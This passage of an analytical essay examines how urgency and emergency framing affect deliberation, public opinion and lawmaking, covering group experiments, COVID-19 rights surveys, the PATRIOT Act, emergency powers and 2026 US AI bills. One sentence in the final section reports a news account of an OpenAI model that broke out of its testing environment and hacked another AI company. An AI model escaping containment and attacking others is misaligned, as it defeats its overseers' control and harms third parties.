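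Organisations may fall back on old methods too. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) that threats make individuals, groups and organisations more rigid. They consult fewer sources of information and rely on what they already know. Control moves towards the top, and formal procedures become more important. This can help when the threat is familiar, as a house fire is to a fire brigade, because the well-practised response is often the right one. When the threat is new, the same rigidity prevents the organisation from finding a response that works.

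Their article builds a theory from earlier studies of disasters, stress and failing companies, and doesn't report an experiment with an effect size. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose under risk, predicts nearly the opposite in some cases, since people who expect a loss often gamble to avoid it. A threatened government could plausibly cling to its usual plan or stake everything on a drastic one. The claim about centralised control is the most relevant to democracy, and it doesn't depend on which the government chooses.

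### Groups against the clock

Groups are bad at combining what their members know, though this is how deliberation is supposed to help. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so that no one person could see how strong the candidate was, fewer than a quarter of groups did, even though the members together still had all the facts.

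Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. Groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They spent most of their discussion on facts that everyone already had.

A time limit could make this worse because of the order in which groups discuss information. James Larson and colleagues (1996) showed medical teams videos of patients, with some details in every member's version and others in only one. The teams tended to discuss the shared details first and the others later. Cutting a discussion short would then mostly remove the part in which people learn something new.

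Deadlines also affect how groups treat dissent. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts choosing a site for a work camp. One member of each group was primed to argue for an unpopular choice, and the others judged this dissenter more harshly for objecting close to the deadline than for objecting early. Eraldo De Grada, Kruglanski and two colleagues (1999) asked groups of four to act as managers dividing a bonus among employees. Groups under time pressure pushed members harder to conform, and a few people did more of the talking. If deliberation is an exchange of reasons among equals, the groups under time pressure deliberated less, whatever the quality of their decisions.

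Janice Kelly and Steven Karau (1999) found that time pressure could improve or worsen the decisions of three-person groups, depending on the preferences members brought to the discussion. This makes sense if a hurried group mostly accepts its first impression, because it will then decide well when that impression is right.

Results on cooperation are also mixed. Wilson and Orlove report that time pressure makes bargaining less efficient and disagreement more common, but generally increases cooperation in games where the players gain by working together. Later evidence has weakened the finding on cooperation. That finding rests partly on a 2012 study in which people who had to decide quickly gave more to a common pool. When 21 laboratories repeated one of the study's experiments in 2017, they found practically no difference overall.

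### Droughts, fires and rising seas

Wilson and Orlove's *Climate urgency* (2021) reviews evidence about climate decisions, from laboratory experiments on undergraduates to the work of river managers who plan centuries ahead. In Columbia Climate School's *Does Climate Urgency Lead to Climate Action?*, they summarise the evidence as an inverted U. With very little urgency, people are bored and do nothing. With a moderate amount, they pay attention, look for information and cooperate more. With very high urgency, they become anxious and uncooperative, and spend their energy watching the danger instead of dealing with it.

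Urgency helped in Cape Town. After a drought began in 2015, the city nearly ran out of drinking water, and officials and community groups campaigned to save water before "Day Zero", when the taps would run dry. Residents cut their daily use by about half, and good rains the following year refilled the reservoirs. A minority panicked, and people fought over spring water and hoarded it. In the Pacific island nation of Kiribati, village elders and leaders were more interested in projects that would help in "the time of the grandchildren" than in projects for later generations.

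The case against high urgency comes from a wildfire evacuation in northern Ontario in July 2011. The fires approached a remote Indigenous community faster than managers had expected. Managers hurriedly planned a partial evacuation, failed to ensure proper care for the most vulnerable, and split households between shelters hundreds of kilometres apart. They then switched to a full evacuation, which caused more confusion.

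Wilson and Orlove were surprised to find such similar patterns among New Zealand officials, Fijian villagers, Californian water users, Dutch and Danish city governments, and forest managers in Sweden and Canada. The range of cases is impressive, but an inverted U is easy to see after the event, when an observer can call urgency moderate where people acted well and too high where they acted badly. The cases share no scale of urgency for predicting where the peak lies.

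The examples also have other explanations. Cape Town imposed strict water limits and higher charges, so the campaign alone doesn't explain the savings. The Kiribati elders were comparing near projects with distant ones, so their example concerns imminence more than urgency. In Ontario, managers actually had too little time, and calmer people might have made the same mistakes. The evidence that a feeling of urgency moves people from indifference to action is stronger than the evidence that it becomes harmful beyond some point.

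Still, in the successful cases, unlike in Ontario, people knew what to do. Cape Town's posters, for example, paired the warning with specific ways to save water. Urgency supplies the motivation people need to carry out a known remedy, but officials who must first work out what the remedy is need time, information and people who will tell them they are wrong.

### From seconds to months

Unlike a person watching dots in an experiment, legislators can sleep on a decision, order a study or call an expert, so they can improve the evidence as well as wait for more of it. They also disagree about what they want. In the drift-diffusion model, one answer is correct, but there may be no correct answer when one party puts liberty first and another puts safety first. The model's percentages and times therefore don't transfer to legislatures, and neither do laboratory findings about stress that lasts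 a few minutes.

Connie Gersick studied longer periods in *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), following eight teams whose projects lasted from a week to six months. Each team settled on an approach almost at once and kept to it until about halfway to its deadline, however long the project. Then it dropped old habits, took in outside views and changed direction. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a deadline can prompt people to reconsider their approach as well as to stick to it, if the first half gives them enough time to learn something.

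Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock (1977) scored diplomatic messages and leaders' speeches from five international crises on whether they recognised several points of view and connected them. The scores were lower in the crises of 1914 and 1950, which ended in war, than in those of 1911, 1948 and 1962, which did not. So leaders can think in complex ways under extreme pressure, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The study can't show that simple thinking caused the wars, because leaders who have already decided to fight have less reason to consider the other side.

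Wilson and Orlove said in 2019 that it was unclear how far the laboratory findings apply to climate decisions, with their long delays and deep uncertainty, and the same caution applies to lawmaking. The findings about groups probably carry over best, because they depend on who knows what and who is willing to speak, which matter in a parliament however long its debates last. A parliament also has some protection that a group of students lacks, because the opposition's job is to find faults and members must defend their votes in public, which resembles the condition that made the trainee teachers grade more fairly.

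That protection works only if people have time to use it. A parliament that cuts its hearings on a bill from three weeks to two days will probably still hear from the ministry and from large organisations with a statement ready. It is more likely to miss people who would have needed the first week to find out that the bill affected them.

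## What emergency language does to public opinion

Legislators answer to voters, and ministers and campaigners often call a danger an emergency to raise voters' support for action. Critics worry that the word will also make people tolerate coercion or neglect other problems. Researchers test these effects by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a message and comparing the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the message. Most of the experiments concern climate change and COVID-19, and a few concern AI.

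### Stronger words, same support

In 2019 *The Guardian* adopted the terms "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" to convey urgency. Psychologists later compared such terms in a survey of 5,137 Americans, described in *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (The Conversation, 2024). The familiar terms "climate change" and "global warming" elicited as much concern and sense of urgency as the stronger ones, and sometimes more. Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly. Support for climate policy and willingness to eat less red meat were about the same whichever term people saw, according to the University of Southern California's Price School.

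The stronger terms may even backfire. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, varied the wording of news stories styled as Twitter posts. Calling climate change an emergency or a crisis did not make readers more engaged with it, but they found "climate emergency" stories less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" ones. A story's focus, either on the effects of climate change or on action against it, affected readers more consistently than the term did.

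Swapping one term for another is a weak test, because most people already have an opinion about climate change. Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021) studied urgency more directly in *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. In Cell Press' *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us*, Rinscheid explains the study's premise that politicians seemed to avoid strict climate policies for fear of a backlash, and that citizens might support such policies if they heard more about the urgency.

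The study gave little support to that idea. People who saw climate change as urgent were more likely to favour policies that would place little burden on them, but no more likely to favour policies that would visibly change how they live. Changing how messages presented the time scale raised neither support nor dread. Information about demand-side measures, which cut emissions by changing what people consume, did raise support for the policies that would visibly change how people live.

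People who feel more urgency can be more likely to support a policy even though messages about urgency don't increase support. Someone who trusts climate scientists will probably feel that the problem is urgent and favour the policy, and one more message won't change either view. The message may also fail to make anyone feel more urgency, which would explain why dread didn't rise. Even if it succeeded, the policy would cost just as much, and a commuter who thinks climate change is extremely urgent would still have to pay the higher fuel price.

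This is compatible with Kohl's finding that an article with a climate deadline raised support for political action. The article gave readers an argument as well as a label, and they could support political action in general without giving anything up.

An average effect of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026) asked 12,325 people in six European countries to rate three EU proposals: more renewable energy, greater efficiency and a minimum energy tax. About half first read a text about floods, droughts and food prices, and the others read one about the invasion of Ukraine and energy shortages. Average support was 4.76 out of 7 after the climate text and 4.79 after the energy text, a difference that chance could easily produce.

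The climate text nevertheless raised support among people who said the climate crisis had done most to change how they saw their future, and lowered it among those who named immigration or the economy. People who named climate made up about a quarter of the sample, so a rise of 0.3 points among them and a fall of 0.1 among everyone else would have left the average unchanged. Both texts described a crisis, so the experiment can't show how either compares with a calm introduction. The results suggest that naming a particular emergency can change who supports a policy even when overall support stays the same.

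Frightening material can also make people angry. Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, showed some of their 570 British participants a Greenpeace film about Welsh villages facing the rising sea. The others watched a physics demonstration about greenhouse gases. Average anger about climate change was 72 out of 100 after the film and 64 after the demonstration. The film had no direct effect on willingness to act, measured with 12 items ranging from buying second-hand goods to campaigning. Angrier people were more willing to act, and the researchers conclude that the film worked indirectly through anger. But they randomised only what people watched, so the link between anger and willingness may instead reflect how much people already cared about the climate.

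### Obedience in a crisis

Emergency language might increase support for coercion even if it does little to build support for ordinary policies. In the winter of 2020–21, Hirsch (2022), in *Becoming authoritarian for the greater good?*, asked 1,480 people in Germany and 1,511 in Spain how much they agreed with four statements about obeying leaders and punishing or shunning people who deviate. Some saw general versions, and others saw versions about COVID-19 or climate change. These were the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

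| Country | General | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.42 | 5.18 | 4.57 |
| Spain | 4.46 | 5.03 | 4.89 |

The COVID-19 versions raised agreement by about half a standard deviation in Germany and slightly less in Spain, a substantial shift for a change of wording. The climate effect in Germany was much smaller and became statistically significant only after Hirsch adjusted for people's general authoritarian leanings and trust in science.

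Hirsch also found that the shift was largest among people who usually reject authoritarian ideas. In most comparisons, it was also larger among people who trust science. This could mean that coercion appeals to more than natural authoritarians, but the wording may explain part of the result. The general version was about severe punishment for people who don't follow social rules, while the climate version was about severe punishment for polluters. Polluters harm other people, so wanting them punished is consistent with liberal views.

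The statements about obedience are better evidence, because their wording changed little apart from the mention of a crisis. Hirsch's exploratory analysis suggests that these statements produced most of the average increase. So mentioning a crisis probably makes obedience more acceptable, at least when people can assume that obedience means wearing a mask or staying at home. The evidence that it changes liberals' views in particular is weaker, because the differences between liberal and authoritarian respondents came mainly from the statements about punishment and shunning, where the wording changed more.

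Spaiser and colleagues tested whether a threat makes people more authoritarian in general, for example more likely to want harsher penalties for criminals. The film had no such effect across the whole sample. It made only those who already valued conformity over personal autonomy slightly more authoritarian. Spaiser and colleagues suspect that these people suppress their anger at the authorities and direct it at those who don't conform, but they acknowledge other explanations. The sample was also mostly female and didn't represent the British public. Even so, the slight change they found in some people falls far short of a general public demand for strong rule.

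### Rights during the pandemic

During COVID-19, researchers could ask about restrictions that governments were actually imposing or considering. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early in the pandemic, about 61% of Americans, over 80% of Chinese respondents and 42% of Japanese respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights to protect public health. Across all the weekly surveys, which did not include China, 57% of respondents would have suspended democratic procedures and given their leader more power during the crisis.

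Alsan and colleagues tested whether fear caused this willingness. They used weekly changes in local deaths, which affect people's fear for reasons that have little to do with their politics. They also ran an experiment in which some people learned how fast the virus could spread and saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. In both cases, more fear made people more willing to give up rights. A one-standard-deviation rise in fear closed 68 to 83% of the gap in willingness between the average American and the average Chinese respondent.

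That result needs careful interpretation because neither the deaths nor the message raised fear by close to a standard deviation, and the message raised it by only 0.13 standard deviations. The estimate for a full standard deviation is essentially the change in willingness divided by the change in fear. For sacrificing one's own rights, that estimate is 16 percentage points, which implies that the message itself added about two points. The percentage-point results for local deaths have the same pattern.

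| Willing to | Effect of one standard deviation more fear | Effect of one standard deviation more local deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice own rights | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Let the government control the media | 17.4 | 1.3 |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 | 1.9 |

One alarming message therefore changes few minds, though an event that terrified a whole country could change many. The estimate of 16 points also rests on the assumption that the message worked only through fear. But the message included an explanation of how distancing slows the virus, which may have convinced some people, without frightening them further, that restrictions work. If so, the estimate is too high.

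The averages also hide differences between groups in their willingness to give up the rights. People in the poorest quarter of the population were 14 points less willing than those in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. Alsan and colleagues connect the second difference with Black Americans' long struggle for those rights. A government that relied on the majority's consent could easily overlook the people with the most reason to refuse.

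Someone who agrees to sacrifice "rights" may be thinking of a few weeks at home, so Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis*, distinguished intrusive measures, such as mask rules, from illiberal ones that restrict political rights. In May 2020 they asked 1,450 Americans and 1,750 Britons to choose between pairs of policy packages whose contents varied at random.

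Americans and Britons both tended to avoid packages under which the police could detain rule-breakers without appeal, or the news media could not contradict officials about the virus. Americans also avoided packages that banned all protests or postponed elections. Britons barely cared about the timing of elections, and accepted a total ban on protests as readily as protests with social distancing. These effects were small. People who were more afraid of the virus supported restrictions in general more strongly, but not illiberal ones in particular. *Democracy Amid Pandemic*, an Austrian experiment, also did not find that feeling affected by COVID-19 had the expected effect.

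These results look far more reassuring than those of Alsan and colleagues, but the two teams asked different questions. Alsan and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a measure and mentioned its benefit, such as swift government action, while Arceneaux and colleagues had them choose between alternatives. The same person could accept government control of the media when asked about it alone and still prefer a package without it. If that explains most of the difference, the public will accept a lot when leaders offer a single plan, but will often choose a less restrictive one if somebody proposes it. That is a reason to let an opposition present alternatives even in an emergency.

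Party loyalty didn't always override these preferences. In July 2020 Arceneaux and colleagues asked Americans about postponing that year's presidential election until it was safe to vote in person. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support was 0.36 among Republicans and 0.25 among Democrats. Telling people that the Trump administration favoured keeping the option open had no detectable effect on support in either party.

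Willingness to give up rights also fell fairly soon, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between March and mid-June 2020, while cases and fear were falling too. *The effect of risk framing on support for restrictive government policy* cites Gallup International polls in which the share of people willing to sacrifice some rights fell from 75% in March to 70% in December worldwide, and from 60% to 39% in Russia. Far more people were dying each day in December than in March, so fading danger can't explain the whole decline. Perhaps people had grown used to the virus or tired of the restrictions.

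Information about abuses can also reduce people's willingness to give up rights in an emergency. *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic* (Alsan et al.) describes an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who read how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice their own rights, but no more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

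### Whether AI warnings distract

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often object that the warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this objection: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes a more elaborate version, in which the warnings create hype and investment that distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the hype and the warnings, and more investment need not mean less attention to present harms.

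The simplest version of the claim is that people who worry about extinction worry less about everything else. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

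Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause those harms than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing the dozens of hypotheses they had registered in advance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a tiny change in the opposite direction that was indistinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the existential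 headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

This is good evidence that reading a few headlines once does not distract people. But people can give two dangers the same high rating without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited hearing days and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim would require records of how legislators, regulators and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent.

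Lindahl and colleagues worry about the opposite kind of distraction, in which pandemics, wars and energy shortages push slower dangers such as climate change down the list of priorities. If they are right, people who warn of distant catastrophes have at least as much reason to fear distraction as their critics do.

### What concern leaves open

Concern about AI is now high in the United States. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

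Neither figure shows which policies people would accept. Someone who is very concerned might want safety tests before a company releases a model, a halt to the training of larger models, or a government takeover of the leading laboratories. These policies differ greatly in cost and in how much power they give the state. If public opinion on AI follows the same pattern as opinion on climate change, concern will predict support for rules that fall on a few companies better than support for rules that take away a tool people use every day. A politician who cites the 73% as a mandate for a particular policy is claiming more than the respondents said.

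Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Alsan and colleagues did more than most researchers to check them. They offered people a link to a contact-tracing app, and those whom the message had made more afraid were more likely to want it. In a separate test, participants decided whether $1,000 of the researchers' money should go to groups that defend civil liberties, and whether the researchers should promote petitions against lockdowns, curfews and compulsory vaccination. Their choices fitted their survey answers well. But asking for a link or giving away somebody else's money is much easier than obeying a curfew for a month or joining a banned protest.

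Emergency language can affect policy without a lasting change in opinion. Governments adopted lockdowns in the spring of 2020, when public willingness to give up rights was high. That willingness later declined, but the decline could not by itself undo those decisions.

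## How alarm turns into law and emergency power

The lasting effect of an alarm depends heavily on which laws a government passes in the first few weeks, because those laws stay in force until they expire or are repealed. The United States enacted a major new law 45 days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and there is now more than two decades of evidence about what happened to the powers it granted.

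### Forty-five days

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001. The act made it easier for investigators to tap phones, search a home and tell the occupant only afterwards, and demand records from banks, phone companies and libraries. The Justice Department had sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks, and Attorney General John Ashcroft wanted a vote within days. The department had sought some of these powers since the 1990s, so it had proposals ready when most others had barely begun to think about the subject.

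Congress deliberated at first. The House Judiciary Committee, which included some of the most conservative and most liberal members of the House, rewrote the draft and approved the result 36 to 0. House leaders then replaced that version with one much closer to the Senate's, and the House passed the replacement the same day, before most members could have read it. In the Senate, Russ Feingold of Wisconsin proposed amendments to narrow the surveillance powers. His own party's leader asked senators to reject them because they might upset a deal with the White House.

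Party leaders settled the final text in private talks instead of a formal conference between the two chambers. The House debated it for 40 minutes under a procedure that allows no amendments, and passed it by 357 to 66. The Senate then passed it by 98 to 1, with Feingold casting the only vote against. Congressional offices had closed because of letters containing anthrax, so many staff could not get to their desks.

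Some of the committee's safeguards survived. The Justice Department had wanted to hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, but the act required it to charge them or begin deporting them within seven days. Congress also added a sunset clause, under which 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire on 31 December 2005 unless renewed. The committee had wanted them to expire two years earlier.

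### What became of the temporary powers

| Powers | Original end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 16 temporary provisions | End of 2005 | Congress made them permanent in March 2006 |
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, and Section 215, on business records | End of 2005 | Congress renewed them several times, and they lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree |
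| Delayed-notice searches and national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval | None | They stayed in force, with later amendments |

Congress spent much of 2005 considering whether to renew the Patriot Act, held many hearings, and still kept nearly all of it. The law, though passed in a hurry, may have been mostly sound. But removing a power in 2005 was also politically harder than refusing to grant it would have been in 2001, because investigators were now using the powers every day and a member who voted to remove one risked being blamed for the next attack.

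Section 215 was among the provisions that Congress kept temporary, but its sunset clause did little good for years. The section let the FBI ask a secret court for records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that this could cover the phone records of nearly everybody in the country, showing who called whom and when. Some members of Congress received classified briefings about the programme, but the public and many other members did not know about it when Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011.

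Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, then found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was due to expire on 1 June, which gave reformers leverage, and Congress ended the bulk collection a day later. The sunset clause worked well, but only after nine years and after a leak had shown people what they were voting on.

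Investigators also used some of the permanent powers far more widely than the public debate in 2001 had suggested. The FBI made about 8,500 requests through national security letters in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, who also found that agents had misused the letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, counted 11,129 requests for delayed-notice searches in the year to September 2013, of which most concerned drugs and 51 concerned terrorism. Using the searches this way was legal because the text had covered any federal crime from the start, and a longer debate might have drawn attention to that scope.

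### Do emergencies damage democracies?

The PATRIOT Act is a single case, from a country with strong courts that passed it without suspending the constitution. Other governments declare formal states of emergency, which give the executive emergency powers, or temporary legal authority to bypass ordinary limits. Lührmann and Rooney's working paper *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) compared years with and without such declarations in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The published version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%.

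These are relative figures. If a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. Because the estimate changed between the two versions, readers should probably not rely heavily on the exact number.

A harder problem is that a country with riots, a failing economy or an ambitious president is more likely to declare an emergency and also more likely to lose its democracy, whether or not it declares one. In an invented example, fragile democracies erode in 20% of years and sound ones in 5%, regardless of whether they are under a state of emergency. The fragile ones spend half their years under an emergency, and the sound ones an eighth.

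| | Fragile years | Sound years | Years with erosion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under an emergency | 100 | 100 | 25 | 12.5% |
| No emergency | 100 | 700 | 55 | 6.9% |

Comparing the two rates would show that erosion was 82% more likely under an emergency, although the emergencies had no effect on it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar wealth or recent histories, but they cannot measure whether a president was already planning to seize power. Lührmann and Rooney called emergencies both a "symptom" and an "accelerator" of decline in the subtitle of their working paper.

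Natural disasters partly avoid the problem, because earthquakes don't depend on a country's politics. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democracy declined after emergencies that governments declared over domestic man-made events, such as unrest, but not after natural disasters. This suggests that the legal declaration alone does little damage, and that the political conflict behind it, or a leader's use of that conflict, does more. But emergencies over floods and storms also tend to be short and local, which gives leaders less opportunity for abuse. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government.

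Case studies can show how a leader turns a temporary power into a permanent one. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Turkey's government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and used it to purge judges, academics and civil servants and to close news outlets. While the emergency still restricted political activity, the country adopted a new constitution that gave the president wide powers to rule by decree. By the time the emergency ended in 2018, the government no longer needed it. Hungary's government declared one emergency after another from 2015, over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often used them for unrelated purposes.

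The institute chose all five countries because their democracies had declined, so the study can't show how often an emergency leads to decline. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. Two of the five cases include a successful correction. India's government amended the constitution in the 1970s to limit judges' power to review emergencies, and the country later reversed the amendment. South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the parliament. Large crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some of the security forces hesitated. The attempt failed within hours, and the president later lost office.

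### Emergency powers and lives saved

COVID-19 gave almost every government a reason to seek new powers at the same time, which made it an unusually good opportunity to compare them. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, April 2020) rated the danger to democracy in each country for V-Dem, a Gothenburg research institute that measures democracy worldwide. It checked for nine kinds of violation, including open-ended executive power, discrimination, limits on the press and arbitrary enforcement.

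A single severe violation was enough for a country to be rated high risk. Forty-eight countries were rated high risk, 34 medium risk and 47 low risk, while 25 closed autocracies were left out because they had little democracy left to lose. In Hungary, a law of 30 March let the prime minister rule by decree with no end date and made some reporting about the virus punishable by up to five years in prison.

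These ratings warn of democratic decline but don't measure whether it followed. Lührmann and colleagues also raised a country's rating by one level if its democracy had already declined substantially over the previous ten years. That makes sense for a warning, but it means the ratings are not evidence that the pandemic caused the decline. The 47 low-risk countries are more informative because they show that a government could respond to the virus without dismantling the checks on its power. Edgell and colleagues later studied 144 countries and found that governments that violated democratic standards in 2020 did not have lower reported death rates. Governments that restrict the press may also report deaths less honestly, which would make their record look better than it was.

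About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions, and they vary in how much power they give the executive. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had stronger emergency powers, after adjusting for the severity of each disaster. They had expected fewer deaths, in line with the usual argument that emergency powers save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their own power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

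The result does not show that emergency powers kill people, because poor or badly run states may both write stronger powers into their constitutions and build houses that collapse. Death counts after disasters are often unreliable, and many earthquake victims die before any official can declare an emergency. A constitution also shows which powers a government may use, not which ones it used. Still, the result shifts the burden of proof, because if strong emergency powers saved many lives in disasters, the data should have shown some sign of it. But floods and earthquakes are a poor guide to a war or an engineered pandemic, where speed might matter more.

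### War without a vote

The United States does not require any debate before a nuclear launch. The president alone can order one, without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive. After officers had detected it and briefed the president, perhaps ten minutes would remain for the decision.

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this arrangement is incompatible with the Constitution and with democracy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that a large assembly has to hear the evidence and vote in public. Scarry reads the debates over the country's five declared wars and finds members asking for proof and answering objections.

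Ordinary war also depends on a second kind of consent. A president who wants to invade a country needs hundreds of thousands of people to carry weapons, and they can refuse. Scarry reads the Second Amendment's right to bear arms as a way to preserve this check by spreading military power across the population. A nuclear launch takes only a few people, so it bypasses both checks and leaves the president with the power of a monarch. Scarry thinks a country can undo this only by getting rid of the weapons.

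The historical part of the argument is open to doubt. Harry Truman took personal control of the atomic bomb in August 1945, after the destruction of Nagasaki, and ordered the military to drop no more without his permission, so concentrating the power in the president was originally a restraint. Congress has not declared war since 1942, as Scarry stresses, but it has voted to authorise several wars since. Presidents have also fought conventional wars without declarations, so nuclear weapons can't fully explain why Congress stopped declaring war.

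A vote in Congress also does not guarantee much deliberation. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one member of the House voting no. The authorisation had no end date, and later presidents relied on it to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

Scarry's argument is strongest against a first strike. The half-hour limit applies only when enemy missiles are already in the air. A president considering using nuclear weapons first could have days or weeks to decide, which would usually leave time to ask Congress. Presidents' sole authority is therefore much broader than the emergency for which they need it. Since 2016, some members of Congress have tried without success to pass a law requiring a declaration of war before first use. Opponents reply that allies depend on an American threat to use nuclear weapons if a stronger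 army invades them, and that an enemy might not believe a threat that needed a vote. But that objection is about deterrence and has little to do with a shortage of time.

### Three months of warnings about AI

Alarm about AI produced no comparable law in the autumn of 2026. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' technology could threaten human existence. On 9 September, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of lawmakers for ignoring these warnings. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described an earlier incident, in July, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company.

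Members of Congress responded with various proposals, some of them older bills that they now promoted harder. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that stood out by early December, which are the last three in this table.

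| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill (July) | Lieu, Moran | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing |
| Kill-switch bill (September) | Kennedy | Require a switch that the companies control, not the government |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced models |
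| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three was law by 4 December, 86 days after the Common Dreams headline and nearly twice as long as Congress took to pass the PATRIOT Act. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait given the pace of AI.

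Some people thought even this was too hasty. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, under the subheading "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and that existing law can deal with each of them with some changes. Lind cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies for dangerous products. Khan also wanted new rules alongside the old ones, so the two agree less than Lind suggests. Existing law works well for a faulty medical chatbot, because a court can punish the company and others will learn from the case, but it is poorly suited to the harm the insiders were warning about, since no courts might survive it.

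People who want strong rules also have reason to fear haste. In October *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. Congress could amend a weak law, but it might consider the matter settled and move on.

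### Deliberation or paralysis?

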